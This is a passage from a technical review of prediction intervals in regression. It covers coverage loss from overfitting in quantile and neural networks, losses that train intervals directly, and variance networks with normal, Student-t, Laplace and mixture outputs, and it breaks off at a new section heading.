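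Computing the leave-one-out results directly requires n fits for every level tried. Gibbs and colleagues found a way to get all n results from one fit. Under the pinball loss, each training point above the fitted quantile pushes it upward with strength τ, and each point below pushes it downward with strength 1 − τ. A linear quantile with d inputs also passes exactly through about d training points, which push with strengths between these two extremes. At the minimum of the loss, all the pushes cancel. Solving the optimisation problem also produces these strengths, known as dual variables, and Gibbs and colleagues prove that their signs give the leave-one-out results. A point that pushes upward lies above the quantile fitted without it, so it counts as a miss, while a point that pushes downward counts as covered.

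A rough count shows how this produces the 86%. With 1,000 training rows, 100 inputs and τ = 0.9, about 100 points lie exactly on the fitted quantile. For small κ their pushes are spread roughly evenly from −0.1 to 0.9, so they average 0.4 and add up to 40. The other 900 points must add up to −40, which requires 50 above the quantile and 850 below it (50 × 0.9 − 850 × 0.1 = −40). Only 5% of training targets therefore lie above the quantile. But about 90 of the 100 points on it push upward, and these would lie above the quantile if they were left out of the fit. The leave-one-out miss rate is therefore (50 + 90)/1,000, or 14%, which gives 86% coverage.

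In the simulations, adjusting the level restored 90% coverage up to about d/n = 0.1. Above that ratio, even levels close to 1 gave less than 90%. The signs of the pushes also explain this limit. As the level approaches 1, the fitted quantile becomes a plane that lies on or above every training target. It still touches about d of them. These all push it upward, and each would lie above the plane if it were left out of the fit. Coverage on new data therefore reaches at most about 1 − d/n, which is 90% when d/n is 0.1. The upper end of a 90% interval has to lie above 95% of targets, so adjusting the level is enough only with at least 20 training rows per input.

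The additive adjustment leaves the level at τ. It fixes the intercept at a constant c, refits the other coefficients, and picks the c that gives the right leave-one-out coverage. Unlike conformalised quantile regression, it needs no calibration set, so it can train on every row. But when d/n was 0.3 or higher, the search almost always ended at the largest constant allowed, and coverage was still too low.

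Both adjustments work at higher ratios once the loss includes a ridge penalty, a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, which limits how closely they can follow the noise. A strong enough penalty can restore coverage by itself, but in the simulations this shrank the coefficients too far and left them less accurate than when the level and the penalty were tuned together.

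Gibbs and colleagues also tested 90% intervals on real data. They predicted crime rates from 400 training rows with up to 99 inputs, and how many times news articles were shared from 200 training rows with up to 55 inputs. The coverage of ordinary quantile regression fell as they added inputs. Among the methods that kept coverage at 90%, including conformalised quantile regression, the level and additive adjustments, both with the penalty, gave the narrowest intervals. Their misses still depended somewhat on the inputs, but less than those of ordinary or conformalised quantile regression.

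### From linear models to networks

Neither the coverage formula nor the leave-one-out shortcut carries over directly to neural networks. The shortcut requires a convex optimisation problem, and training all the layers of a network is not convex. For nonlinear quantile networks, *Nonparametric Quantile Regression* (2022) bounds how far the expected pinball loss can exceed the lowest possible value. One part of the bound grows with the size and depth of the network and shrinks with more data, while another part shrinks as the network grows. As Bai and colleagues point out about earlier results of this type, such bounds limit the size of the coverage error but don't give its direction.

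They also prove a result that may be relevant to large networks. In a linear model with sufficiently more inputs than training rows and symmetric noise, gradient descent on the pinball loss ends at a function that passes through every training target. The training loss is zero for any τ, so the fit does not depend on τ. New targets fall above and below it about equally often, and coverage is close to 50% whether τ is 0.8 or 0.95. Two quantiles trained this way coincide, so the interval between them has zero width.

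Networks with many more parameters than training rows can also come close to fitting every target. In 2021, Bai and colleagues trained several models at τ = 0.9 on six public data sets. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 512 units and trained for a fixed 1,500 passes through the data. In one version of the larger network, they trained only the last layer and left the hidden layers at their random starting weights. Each figure below is the coverage of the upper quantile alone, which should be 90%, averaged over eight runs, each with its own random split into 80% training and 20% test data.

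| Data set | Training rows per input | Linear | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 512, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community (crime rates) | 16 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| STAR (school achievement) | 44 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| MEPS 21 (medical spending) | 90 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |
| MEPS 19 (medical spending) | 91 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| MEPS 20 (medical spending) | 101 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
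| Bike (bicycle rentals) | 484 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |

The wider network covered fewer targets than the narrower one on every data set. On Community, it has about 315,000 parameters for 1,599 training rows, and more than a third of new targets lie above its supposed 90% quantile. Training only the last layer, which has 513 parameters, avoids nearly all of this loss of coverage. Coverage at the other levels tested also moved towards one half. On Community, the wide network covered 56.2% at τ = 0.8 and 74.4% at τ = 0.95. If a 90% interval used this 0.95 quantile as its upper end, and its lower end missed equally often, it would contain only 49% of targets.

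The number of parameters is nevertheless a poor predictor of coverage. On Bike, the wide network has about 273,000 parameters for 8,708 rows and still covers 87.7%. The number of training rows per input is a better predictor, since the coverage of both fully trained networks increases with it across the six data sets. This resembles the role of κ in the theorem, but six data sets is a small sample, and the wide network's coverage differs by more than 5 points between MEPS 19 and MEPS 21, which have almost the same ratio.

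The formula can overstate the drop in coverage even for models that are linear in their trained parameters. For the partly frozen network on Community, setting d to the 513 trained parameters gives a predicted coverage of 77%, but the measured coverage was 87.9%. Bai and colleagues also fitted linear quantiles to subsets of MEPS 20. At κ = 0.2, where the formula gives 82%, coverage was 87.2%. It was still 87.0% when they replaced the real targets with artificial ones that followed a linear model with normal noise, so a wrong model form does not explain the gap. The gap may arise partly because the inputs are not normally distributed. Training may also have stopped before it reached the exact minimum of the training loss, which would leave some of the noise unfitted.

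### What early stopping and regularisation recover

In practice, people usually stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest (early stopping), rather than after a fixed 1,500 passes, and add regularisation to limit overfitting. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) trained quantile networks that also had two hidden layers of 64 units. They chose the number of passes by cross-validation, applied a slight penalty to the weights, and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Without correction on a calibration set, the 90% intervals covered 88.5% of targets on average over 11 data sets, which include the six in the table.

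For comparison, the width-64 networks of Bai and colleagues covered 90.5% on average at τ = 0.95. If the lower quantile is equally inaccurate, a 90% interval would miss about 19% of the time and cover about 81%. Early stopping and regularisation therefore seem to recover most of the lost coverage, although the two experiments also differ in their optimisers and in five of the data sets. An average can also hide large errors in both directions. Romano and colleagues note that quantile networks occasionally produce intervals that are too wide, and that coverage at a nominal 95% ranged from 95% to well below 50% in earlier work by Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, depending on the training settings.

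Coverage is similarly mixed in more recent networks. The survival networks of Huang and colleagues had close to nominal coverage on five of their six groups of patients, but not on METABRIC, a set of breast cancer cases.

Early stopping works less well when the noise varies with the input, as it does in the problems quantile networks are meant for. In *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues (2026) trained a network with the pinball loss on simulated data and tracked its errors separately for low-noise and high-noise inputs. Predictions for high-noise inputs were best early in training, then got worse while those for low-noise inputs were still improving. At the point of lowest overall error, where early stopping would end training, the network had already begun to overfit the high-noise inputs but was still learning the low-noise ones. The pattern disappeared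 when they gave all inputs the same noise level.

Rudenko and colleagues divided the cases in seven large real data sets into five groups by estimated noise and chose a separate stopping point for each group. This reduced the typical prediction error by a median of only 0.18%, with a clear improvement on three data sets and no clear change on the other four. They did not measure coverage. If overfitting lowers coverage in networks as it does in linear models, a single stopping point should leave coverage lowest for the noisiest inputs, even when average coverage looks acceptable.

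*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of uneven coverage. It compares methods on 81 regression data sets with up to about 5,000 training rows each. RealMLP, a conventional network for tabular data, covered less than the nominal 90% overall and fell further short in the worst slice of the input space. XGBoost, which uses decision trees, under-covered severely on both measures, so the problem is not limited to networks.

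Pretrained tabular models did much better. Most of those that Zhao and colleagues tested had close to 90% coverage overall without correction. For three of them, including TabICLv2, which outputs quantiles, coverage was also close to 90% in the worst slice. A likely reason is that these models take the user's training rows as input, together with the new case, instead of fitting their weights to those rows. The weights were already fitted in pretraining on many other data sets. The pretraining loss is computed on rows whose targets the model has not seen, so intervals that are too narrow for the amount of data raise it. An ordinary quantile network computes its pinball loss on the same rows it is fitting, where the overfitted quantile has a lower loss than the true one.

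## Networks trained to output the interval itself

Equal-tailed intervals, the usual output of a quantile network, are wider than necessary when the noise is skewed. For exponential noise with mean 1, the earlier example, the equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 and the shortest one from 0 to 2.30. The shortest interval includes the stretch from 0 to 0.05 and leaves out the equally probable stretch from 2.30 to 3.00, which makes it 0.64 narrower. Several methods therefore train a network to output the two ends directly, using a loss that rewards narrow intervals and penalises missed targets without fixing which quantiles the ends are.

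### From lower-upper bound estimation to the quality-driven loss

Khosravi and colleagues introduced lower-upper bound estimation, or LUBE, in 2011. Its loss is

(mean width / range of the targets) × ( 1 + exp( λ × max(0, (1 − α) − coverage) ) )

where λ is a weight the user chooses. Khosravi and colleagues believed that gradient descent could not minimise this loss, so they used simulated annealing, a random search over the network's parameters. The method became popular for forecasting electricity demand and wind speed. But the loss is a product, and it is zero whenever the width is zero, whatever the coverage. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, report that networks did occasionally end up with such empty intervals.

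Their own quality-driven loss adds the two parts instead of multiplying them. For a batch of n training cases it is

W + λ × n / (α(1 − α)) × max(0, (1 − α) − C)²

C is the share of the batch whose targets fall inside their intervals. W is the mean width of those intervals only, so shrinking an interval that already misses its target does not reduce the loss. The penalty is derived from a likelihood. If each interval captures its target independently with probability 1 − α, the number of captured targets is binomial with variance nα(1 − α), and close to normal for large n. The negative log-likelihood is then proportional to the squared deviation from the expected number, divided by this variance. Pearce and colleagues apply the penalty only when coverage is below 1 − α, and suggest batches of more than 50 cases. With 100 cases and a 90% level, the penalty is 2.8λ at a batch coverage of 85%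 and 0.1λ at 89%.

Gradient descent fails on this loss as it stands. A tiny shift in an endpoint almost never changes how many targets are inside, so the gradient contains only the width term, and every step narrows the intervals. Pearce and colleagues showed this with ten evenly spaced targets and one adjustable endpoint, which kept shrinking past the best value. They replaced the yes-or-no count in C with a smooth one:

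σ( s(y − L) ) × σ( s(U − y) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The product is close to 1 well inside the interval and close to 0 well outside, and s controls how sharply it changes. A value of s = 160 worked well. On the ten standard data sets, ensembles trained this way came closer to nominal coverage than ensembles of variance networks, with intervals about 10% narrower.

### Weaknesses of the quality-driven loss

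Missed targets have little influence on training. With s = 160 and targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a target 0.05 above the upper end produces a gradient on that end about 400 times smaller than a target 0.01 above it does. W also excludes missed cases, so a target missed by more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation has practically no effect on its own interval.

The penalty also depends on chance variation between batches. In a batch of 100, coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so intervals with a true coverage of exactly 90% still cover less than 90% of the points in over 40% of batches. Their average penalty is about λ/2, even for larger batches, because the factor n/(α(1 − α)) cancels the variance of C. At a true coverage of 93%, the average penalty in batches of 100 drops to about 0.04λ. A large λ therefore pushes coverage above the nominal level,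 while a small λ lets the width term pull coverage below it. The right λ depends on the data, so users have to tune it.

A more basic problem is the goal of minimizing mean width at a given overall coverage. Suppose again that the noise has standard deviation 1 for half of all inputs and 3 for the other half. The intervals that reach 90% overall with the smallest mean width cover 96% of targets in the quiet half and only 84% in the noisy half, because each extra point of coverage there requires more width. Their mean width is 6.3, compared with 6.6 for intervals that cover 90% in each half, but their expected interval score is worse, at 8.6 against 8.3. Counting only the captured intervals in the mean width, as W does, gives nearly the same 96%/84% split.

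Finally, C measures coverage on the training data. A flexible network can reach 90% coverage there with narrow intervals that fit the noise, then cover less on new data, as quantile networks do.

### PIVEN, expanded interval minimisation and DualAQD

Later variants each address some of these problems. *Prediction Intervals* (2020) added a third output, a point prediction, with one penalty for its squared error and another that keeps it inside the interval. PIVEN, which Simhavev, Katz and Rokach (2020), in *PIVEN*, introduced soon afterwards, needs no such second penalty. Its third output is a number v between 0 and 1, and the point prediction is

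v × U + (1 − v) × L

which always lies inside the interval and need not be in the middle. Training minimises an equal mix of a quality-driven loss and the error of this point prediction. Every training case contributes to the error, including those whose targets lie outside their intervals, so missed targets now pull on both ends. Simhavev and colleagues report intervals 5% to 17% narrower than those of earlier interval-trained networks.

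Expanded interval minimisation, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2018, stretches or shrinks all intervals in a batch about their centres by a common factor, chosen so that they capture exactly the required share of targets. The loss is their total width after rescaling. Each interval has a smallest factor that makes it reach its target. For the interval [2, 6] and a target of 7, this is 1.5, which gives [1, 7]. For 90% coverage, the common factor is the 90th percentile of these individual factors. A single case would then determine it, so Su and colleagues average the factors close to that percentile. The loss has no coverage penalty and therefore no weight λ to tune, but the method needs large batches and a final rescaling on held-out data.

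In the comparison of rescaled intervals described earlier, this method's 80% intervals for domain names had a mean width of $1,692, compared with $2,402 for the quantile network. Its 90% intervals averaged $2,756, compared with $3,437 for the next best method, the ensemble. The gain on song release years was much smaller, at 15.0 years against 16.0 for 80% intervals. Part of the large gain on prices may come from missing more of the expensive domains, whose intervals add most to the total width. The paper doesn't report coverage by price range, which could show whether this happened. The intervals were also specialised to the level used in training. Those from a network trained for 70% coverage needed a mean width of $3,715 when stretched to reach 90%.

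Morales and Sheppard (2022) proposed DualAQD in *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation*. It uses one network to learn the point prediction and another to learn the interval around it, so that neither task compromises the other. The relative weight of width and coverage adjusts automatically during training, and each batch groups cases with intervals of similar width. On eight benchmark data sets, a simulated data set and crop-yield data, they report nominal coverage with significantly narrower intervals than three other methods. All these favourable results come from the papers that proposed the methods, and the two later comparisons described below do not include any of those methods.

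### Relaxed quantile regression

In *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024) keep the freedom to place the interval but return to a loss that is a sum over individual cases. Let a and b be the network's two outputs, in either order, and let

κ = (y − a) × (y − b)

This product is negative exactly when the target lies between a and b. The loss is

(1 − α) × κ if κ ≥ 0

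α × |κ| if κ < 0

which is the pinball loss at level 1 − α, applied to κ. The smaller output serves as the lower end, so the ends cannot cross.

To find the coverage at the minimum, set the derivatives of the expected loss with respect to a and b to zero. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

(b − a) × ( P(Y lies between a and b) − (1 − α) ) = 0

The interval's coverage is exactly 1 − α unless its two ends coincide. This holds at each input separately, provided the network can represent the solution, because the loss is a sum over cases.

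The remaining equation sets the interval's position by requiring the targets inside it to have the same mean as all targets. For the exponential noise, this gives an interval from 0.08 to 3.93, which is even longer than the equal-tailed one. Pouplin and colleagues therefore add a penalty of λ(b − a)²/2. The penalty lowers coverage by 2λ, so they train at the level 1 − α + 2λ to compensate. Solving the new equations for the exponential noise gives the shortest interval, from 0 to 2.30, at λ = 0.76. A smaller λ gives a longer interval, and a larger λ moves the lower end below zero, where there are no targets. Coverage is 90% throughout, but λ still needs tuning. In a simulation with skewed noise, 80% intervals had a mean width of 1.61 with ordinary quantile regression, 1.72 with the relaxed loss alone and 1.50 with the penalty.

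These coverage results concern the expected loss, which a network trained on a finite sample only approximates. Pouplin and colleagues also state a theorem that coverage is correct on average in finite samples, but its proof treats the fitted interval as if it were fixed before the sample was drawn, and so ignores overfitting. Extreme targets are another concern because a missed target's pull on the interval grows with its distance from the interval, whereas under the pinball loss the pull is constant.

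On real data the advantage over ordinary quantile regression is small. Pouplin and colleagues trained 90% intervals on 12 data sets and used validation data to select the narrowest intervals that reached the required coverage. Average test coverage ranged from 88% to 90% across the data sets for the relaxed version, and from 87% to 93% for ordinary quantile regression. Counting ties within the margin of error, the relaxed version was narrowest on nine data sets and the ordinary one on eight. By mean width alone, ordinary quantile regression was narrower on seven and the relaxed version on four. On three of those four, the ordinary intervals covered 2 to 3 percentage points more. For 70% intervals, ordinary quantile regression was narrower on eight of nine data sets, although it covered only 63% on Boston house prices.

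The quality-driven loss did much worse in the same experiment. Its coverage was close to 90% on 11 data sets but only 62% on the power plant data. Its intervals were between 1.2 and 5 times as wide as those of ordinary quantile regression on nine data sets, and the ratio was far larger on the other three. On one of these, the mean width was 1,077, compared with 0.41 for quantile regression. Pouplin and colleagues attribute this to the loss not penalizing the width of intervals that miss their targets. The comparison may be unfair to the method, because they trained single networks instead of ensembles and used batches of up to 10,000 cases, which greatly increases the coverage penalty. They also printed the loss without the square. Still, the result does not support the earlier finding of narrower intervals.

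### Training on the interval score

The interval score penalises how far each observation falls outside its interval, rather than the shortfall in batch coverage. The nominal level determines the penalty's weight, 2/α, so it needs no tuning. A quantile network trained to predict the two ends of the interval already minimises this score.

The drawback is that the best intervals under this score have equal tails. For the exponential noise, the equal-tailed interval has an expected score of 3.97 and the shortest one 4.30. No targets fall below the shortest interval, but 10% fall above it, twice as many as for the equal-tailed one. For a forecast of costs or waiting times, where high values are the main concern, the longer, equal-tailed interval may well be preferable.

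Some recent work uses the name LUBE for a loss of this kind. One example is *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation* (Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues, 2026), which predicts the gas temperature in Rolls-Royce engines, using data from 122 engines for training and six others for testing. Its "LUBE" loss is the mean width plus 75 times the mean distance by which targets fall outside the interval. This is the interval score with 2/α = 75, not the 2011 loss or the quality-driven one. At its minimum, 1 target in 75 lies beyond each end, which gives 97.3% coverage. A weight of 40 would match the intended 95%. Barry-Straume and colleagues also allowed for retuning the weight on a held-out flight.

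| Method | Coverage (nominal 95%) | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Width plus 75 × miss distance ("LUBE") | 98% | 39.7 °C |
| Variance network | 96% | 37.1 °C |
| Point prediction ± a constant | 94% | 32.2 °C |
| Repeated predictions with dropout | 96% | 70.6 °C |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 35% | 6.8 °C |

The first three methods differ in width roughly as much as expected from their coverage. With normal errors, raising coverage from 94% to 98% requires intervals 24% wider, and the "LUBE" intervals are 23% wider than the constant ones. Raising it from 96% to 98% requires intervals 13% wider, and the "LUBE" intervals are 7% wider than the variance network's. According to the paper, the ensemble's intervals should include a noise term, but they are so much narrower than the constant ones that the term was probably missing.

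The benchmark has only six test engines, and its results by flight phase are inconsistent with its overall results. The constant-width intervals cover more than 99% of targets in each of takeoff, climb and cruise but 94% overall, so the two sets of figures cannot come from the same test cases. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to prefer directly trained intervals to those of a variance network.

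## Networks that output a variance

A variance network predicts the centre and spread of the target instead of the two ends of an interval. The ends then follow from an assumed shape for the noise, usually the normal distribution. One fitted network can therefore give intervals at every nominal level. If the assumed shape is wrong, the intervals are wrong too, and a coverage test at the 90% level doesn't always reveal the error.

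### Two outputs and one loss

Nix and Weigend introduced the method in 1994 in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, giving a regression network a second output for the variance. They passed the raw output u through an exponential to keep the variance positive. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) mentions another option, softplus, which grows only about linearly when u is large.

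Training minimises the Gaussian NLL. For a target y, a predicted mean μ and a predicted variance σ², the loss is, up to a constant,

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger variance shrinks the second term but raises the first, so the network can't make errors cheap by predicting a huge variance everywhere. If σ² is the same fixed number for all inputs, only the squared error matters, as in ordinary regression. The gradients are

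for μ: (μ − y) / σ²

for σ²: ( σ² − (y − μ)² ) / (2σ⁴)

Each target pulls the predicted mean towards itself, with a strength proportional to its distance from the mean divided by the predicted variance. At the same distance, a target with a predicted σ of 3 pulls one-ninth as strongly as one with a σ of 1. This weighting can improve the mean, because targets from noisy regions disturb the fit less. In a simulation by Nix and Weigend, it reduced the squared error on new data from 59.3% of the target's variance to 57.0%, close to the 56.3% that the true function would give. The weighting can also make training unstable.

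The gradient for σ² is zero when the variance equals the squared residual. Averaged over all targets at one input, with the mean held fixed, the best variance is therefore the expected squared residual:

σ² = E[ (y − μ)² ] = noise variance + ( f(x) − μ )²

where f(x) is the true mean. The variance output thus absorbs errors of the mean as well as noise. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and the predicted mean is 0.5 too low. The best variance is 1.25, and the 90% interval is μ ± 1.84. It still covers 90% of targets at that input, but 9% lie above it and only 1% below.

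In real data, error in the predicted mean can contribute more to the predicted variance than noise does. Nix and Weigend predicted the intensity of a laser. The only known noise was a rounding error of at most 0.5, but the predicted standard deviation reached 6.9. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (Ethier, 2025) predicted how much radio signals weaken between transmitter and receiver. The predicted variance was highest for links with a clear line of sight, which are physically simple but were rare in the training data.

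However, the loss contains only training residuals, so the network can learn to predict a larger variance where the mean is wrong only if the error shows up in the training data. In a simulated example in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019), the predicted variance did not rise outside the range of the training data, although the mean was poor there. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* that if the mean overfits, the predicted variance is too low for new data.

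### From a variance to an interval

The interval is μ ± zσ, where z is 1.645 for 90%, 1.960 for 95% and 2.576 for 99%. The interval's ends cannot cross because σ is positive. These multipliers assume that the residuals are symmetric and have the tails of a normal distribution.

The intervals can be accurate when the noise is normal. In the simulation by Nix and Weigend, 67.0% of new targets fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. For the laser data, whose errors are not normal, the shares were 63.1% and 88.0%. The shape of the error distribution can't be the only cause of this shortfall, because the shares for the training cases were 69.4% and 94.9%.

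Ethier trained networks on measurements from five British towns and cities and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. The networks' 95% intervals covered 95.1% of new targets with a mean width of 29.6 decibels. Intervals with a constant width of 27.0 decibels covered 93.2%. If errors are normal, the constant intervals would need a width of about 29.1 decibels to cover 95.1%, so predicting the variance did not make the intervals narrower on average at equal coverage. Coverage varied less between test runs with the predicted variances, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the constant intervals. The residuals divided by their predicted standard deviations were close to normal, with an average skewness (asymmetry) of 0.31 and an average excess kurtosis (tail weight) of 0.22, where a normal distribution has zero for both.

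### What a wrong shape costs

Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise. If its standard deviation is σ, the share of targets within kσ of the centre is

1 − exp( −√2 × k )

Suppose the noise follows a Laplace distribution and a network predicts its mean and variance exactly. Intervals that assume normal noise then cover 83.7% of targets at the 80% level, 90.2% at 90%, 93.8% at 95% and 97.4% at 99%. The 80% intervals are wider than necessary, while the 99% intervals miss 2.6% of targets instead of 1%. Checking coverage only at 90% would not reveal either error.

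Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found a similar pattern on 13 real targets, including molecular properties, house prices and the ages of people in photographs. They trained variance networks with the Gaussian NLL, then multiplied all variances by a constant fitted on held-out data. The table compares the networks' average coverage with the coverage calculated for normal intervals that use the exact mean and variance, under three kinds of noise.

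| Nominal level | Laplace noise | Student-t noise, 3 degrees of freedom | Exponential noise | Measured by Jordahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.7% | 88.7% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 93.7% |
| 95% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.0% |

The measured figures are within 0.6 points of those for Student-t noise, which has even heavier tails than Laplace noise. This does not prove that the noise had such tails, because normal noise produces the same pattern if the predicted variance is too low for some inputs and too high for others. The figures are also averages over very different targets.

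At the lower levels, these networks' intervals were wider than necessary. Their 80% intervals were on average 1.83 times as wide as constant-width intervals from conformal calibration, which covered 80.2% of targets. Their 99% intervals were 4% narrower than the constant-width ones but missed twice as many targets as intended.

Total coverage can hide errors caused by skewed noise. Exponential noise with mean 1 also has standard deviation 1, so the 95% normal interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96. It covers 94.8% of targets, but every miss lies above it, so targets exceed the upper end 5.2% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. The part of the interval below zero contains no targets. Someone using the upper end to plan for high costs or long delays therefore faces about twice the stated risk of exceeding it.

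*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* simulated a more extreme case, in which concrete strengths had gamma noise with a skewness of 6.3 (exponential noise has a skewness of 2). The normal prediction intervals were no longer calibrated.

### Student-t outputs

A Student-t distribution has a location μ, a scale s and a number of degrees of freedom ν, which sets the weight of its tails. Small values of ν give heavy tails, and large values approach the normal distribution. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, trained networks to output all three. With Γ the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, the loss is

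log s + ((ν + 1)/2) × log( 1 + (y − μ)²/(νs²) ) + ½ log(πν) + log Γ(ν/2) − log Γ((ν + 1)/2)

The gradient for μ is

−(ν + 1)(y − μ) / ( νs² + (y − μ)² )

Outliers have much less influence on the predicted mean under the Student-t NLL than under the Gaussian NLL. With ν = 3 and s = 1, the gradient of the Student-t NLL with respect to the mean has magnitude 1 for a target at distance 1 and 0.39 for a target at distance 10. Under the Gaussian NLL with σ = 1, the magnitude at distance 10 is 10.

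The interval is μ ± ts, where t depends on ν and the nominal level. For ν = 3, t is 2.35 at 90% and 5.84 at 99%, so the 99% interval is 2.5 times as wide as the 90% one. For a normal distribution, the ratio is 1.6.

Pourkamali-Anaraki first simulated normal noise and gave 10% of cases extra noise with three times the usual standard deviation. The normal and Student-t 90% intervals each covered 95 of 100 test cases, with mean widths of 6.36 and 5.20. Part of this difference in width is due to the shape of the distribution, because even with the exact variance, the normal 90% interval for this noise is 16% wider than it needs to be.

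In the final experiment, networks of nine sizes predicted an academic performance index between 10 and 100 for 10,000 students. The table gives the range of results across the nine sizes.

| Output of the network | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 89.6% to 97.7% | 9.0 to 199.0 |
| Student-t distribution | 89.6% to 95.7% | 6.7 to 11.0 |
| Quantiles at 0.05 and 0.95 | 89.2% to 90.0% | 6.7 to 10.6 |

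A target confined to 10–100 has a standard deviation of at most 45, so even a normal network that ignored its inputs would need intervals no wider than 148. Four of the nine normal networks exceeded this width. The shape of the noise can't explain that, which suggests that their training failed. Comparing the Student-t networks with the quantile networks is more informative. The Student-t intervals were narrower than the quantile intervals for six sizes, equal for one and wider for two, but the quantile intervals stayed closer to 90% coverage.

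Seitzer and colleagues compared likelihoods on 12 public data sets. Student-t outputs were best, or statistically tied for best, on ten, and the plain Gaussian NLL was on three. They suspect that the Student-t's heavier tails help by allowing for errors in the predicted variance. Likelihood doesn't measure coverage, but these results fit the pattern that Jordahn and colleagues measured.

### Laplace outputs and mixtures

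A Laplace output has a location μ and a scale b, with loss

log b + |y − μ| / b

The absolute error makes μ an estimate of the median. For a fixed μ, the best b is the expected absolute error, so extreme targets affect it less than they affect a variance. The interval is μ ± b × ln(1/α), or 2.30b on each side at 90% and 4.61b at 99%.

If the noise is normal, a fitted Laplace distribution gives 90% and 99% intervals that are too wide. With noise of standard deviation 1, the best b is 0.80. The 90% interval is then 12% too wide and covers 93.4% of outcomes, while the 99% interval is 43% too wide and covers almost all of them. Like the normal and Student-t distributions, the Laplace distribution is symmetric, so it can't represent skewed noise.

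Mixture density networks, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, can. They describe the target by m normal distributions and output a weight πⱼ, a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each. The loss is

−log Σ πⱼ × N(y; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

where N is the normal density. As *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) explains, more components allow the mixture to approximate a wider range of shapes. They also add outputs to estimate. Hjorth (1999), in *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks*, simplified the problem by fixing the means and variances in advance, so that the network learns only the weights. With narrow components, this resembles the bins of the TabPFN models.

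No simple formula gives the quantiles of a mixture, but a numerical search finds the end q at level τ by solving

Σ πⱼ × Φ( (q − μⱼ)/σⱼ ) = τ

Mixtures are most useful when the target has two likely values. Suppose half of all targets are normally distributed around 0 and half around 10, both groups with standard deviation 1. A single normal distribution gives a 90% interval 16.8 wide, while the equal-tailed 90% interval of the correct mixture is 12.6 wide. Because few targets lie between the two groups, two separate ranges with a total width of 6.6 would also cover 90% of them.

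Jordahn and colleagues tested a mixture whose components share one mean and differ only in variance, which gives heavy tails but no skew. For comparison, they fitted a single normal variance to the same network features and held-out data. Widths are relative to those of the constant-width conformal intervals.

| Nominal level | Coverage, single normal | Width | Coverage, mixture | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
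| 80% | 81.7% | 1.16 | 88.6% | 1.46 |
| 90% | 89.4% | 1.00 | 94.3% | 1.40 |
| 95% | 93.2% | 0.87 | 96.8% | 1.33 |
| 99% | 96.9% | 0.62 | 98.8% | 1.03 |

The mixture nearly fixed coverage at 99%, but its intervals were much too wide at the lower levels. The single normal had a better interval score at 80%, 90% and 95%, and the mixture had a slightly better one at 99%.

### Variance networks or quantile networks

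Kucharski, Gąska and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology*, used both kinds of network to predict the roughness of machined surfaces. Their quantile network learned the 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95 quantiles, so it can give 80% and 90% intervals with equal tails, but not a 99% one. Their variance network can give all three intervals from one mean and one standard deviation, but only by assuming that the noise is normal. The quantile network doesn't assume any particular distribution.

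If the assumed shape is right, it makes the outer quantiles much easier to estimate, because every case helps to determine μ and σ. For n independent values with normal noise, the standard error of μ + zσ is roughly

σ × √( (1 + z²/2) / n )

With 1,000 values and σ = 1, the standard error of the estimated 0.995 quantile is 0.07 if the noise is assumed to be normal, compared with 0.15 without that assumption. But if the noise is Laplace with the same standard deviation, the normal formula gives 2.58 when the true quantile is 3.26, an error of 0.68 that more data will not remove.

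Users can detect such errors by counting misses above and below the interval separately at each nominal level they need. At 99%, this requires a fairly large test set. With 1,000 independent cases, the miss rate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the 2.6% caused by Laplace noise would be clearly distinguishable from 1%. With 100 cases, the expected number of misses is two or three instead of one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

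## How training a variance network goes wrong

A variance network can give bad intervals even if the assumed shape of the noise is right. The true mean and variance minimise the expected Gaussian NLL, but gradient descent may not reach them, and on a finite training set the loss may have no minimum at all. Training can give too little weight to the points the network fits badly, the predicted variances can shrink towards zero, and the features learned for the mean can lack information needed to predict the variance. Each problem has remedies, but some remedies make another problem worse.

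### Neglect of poorly fitted points

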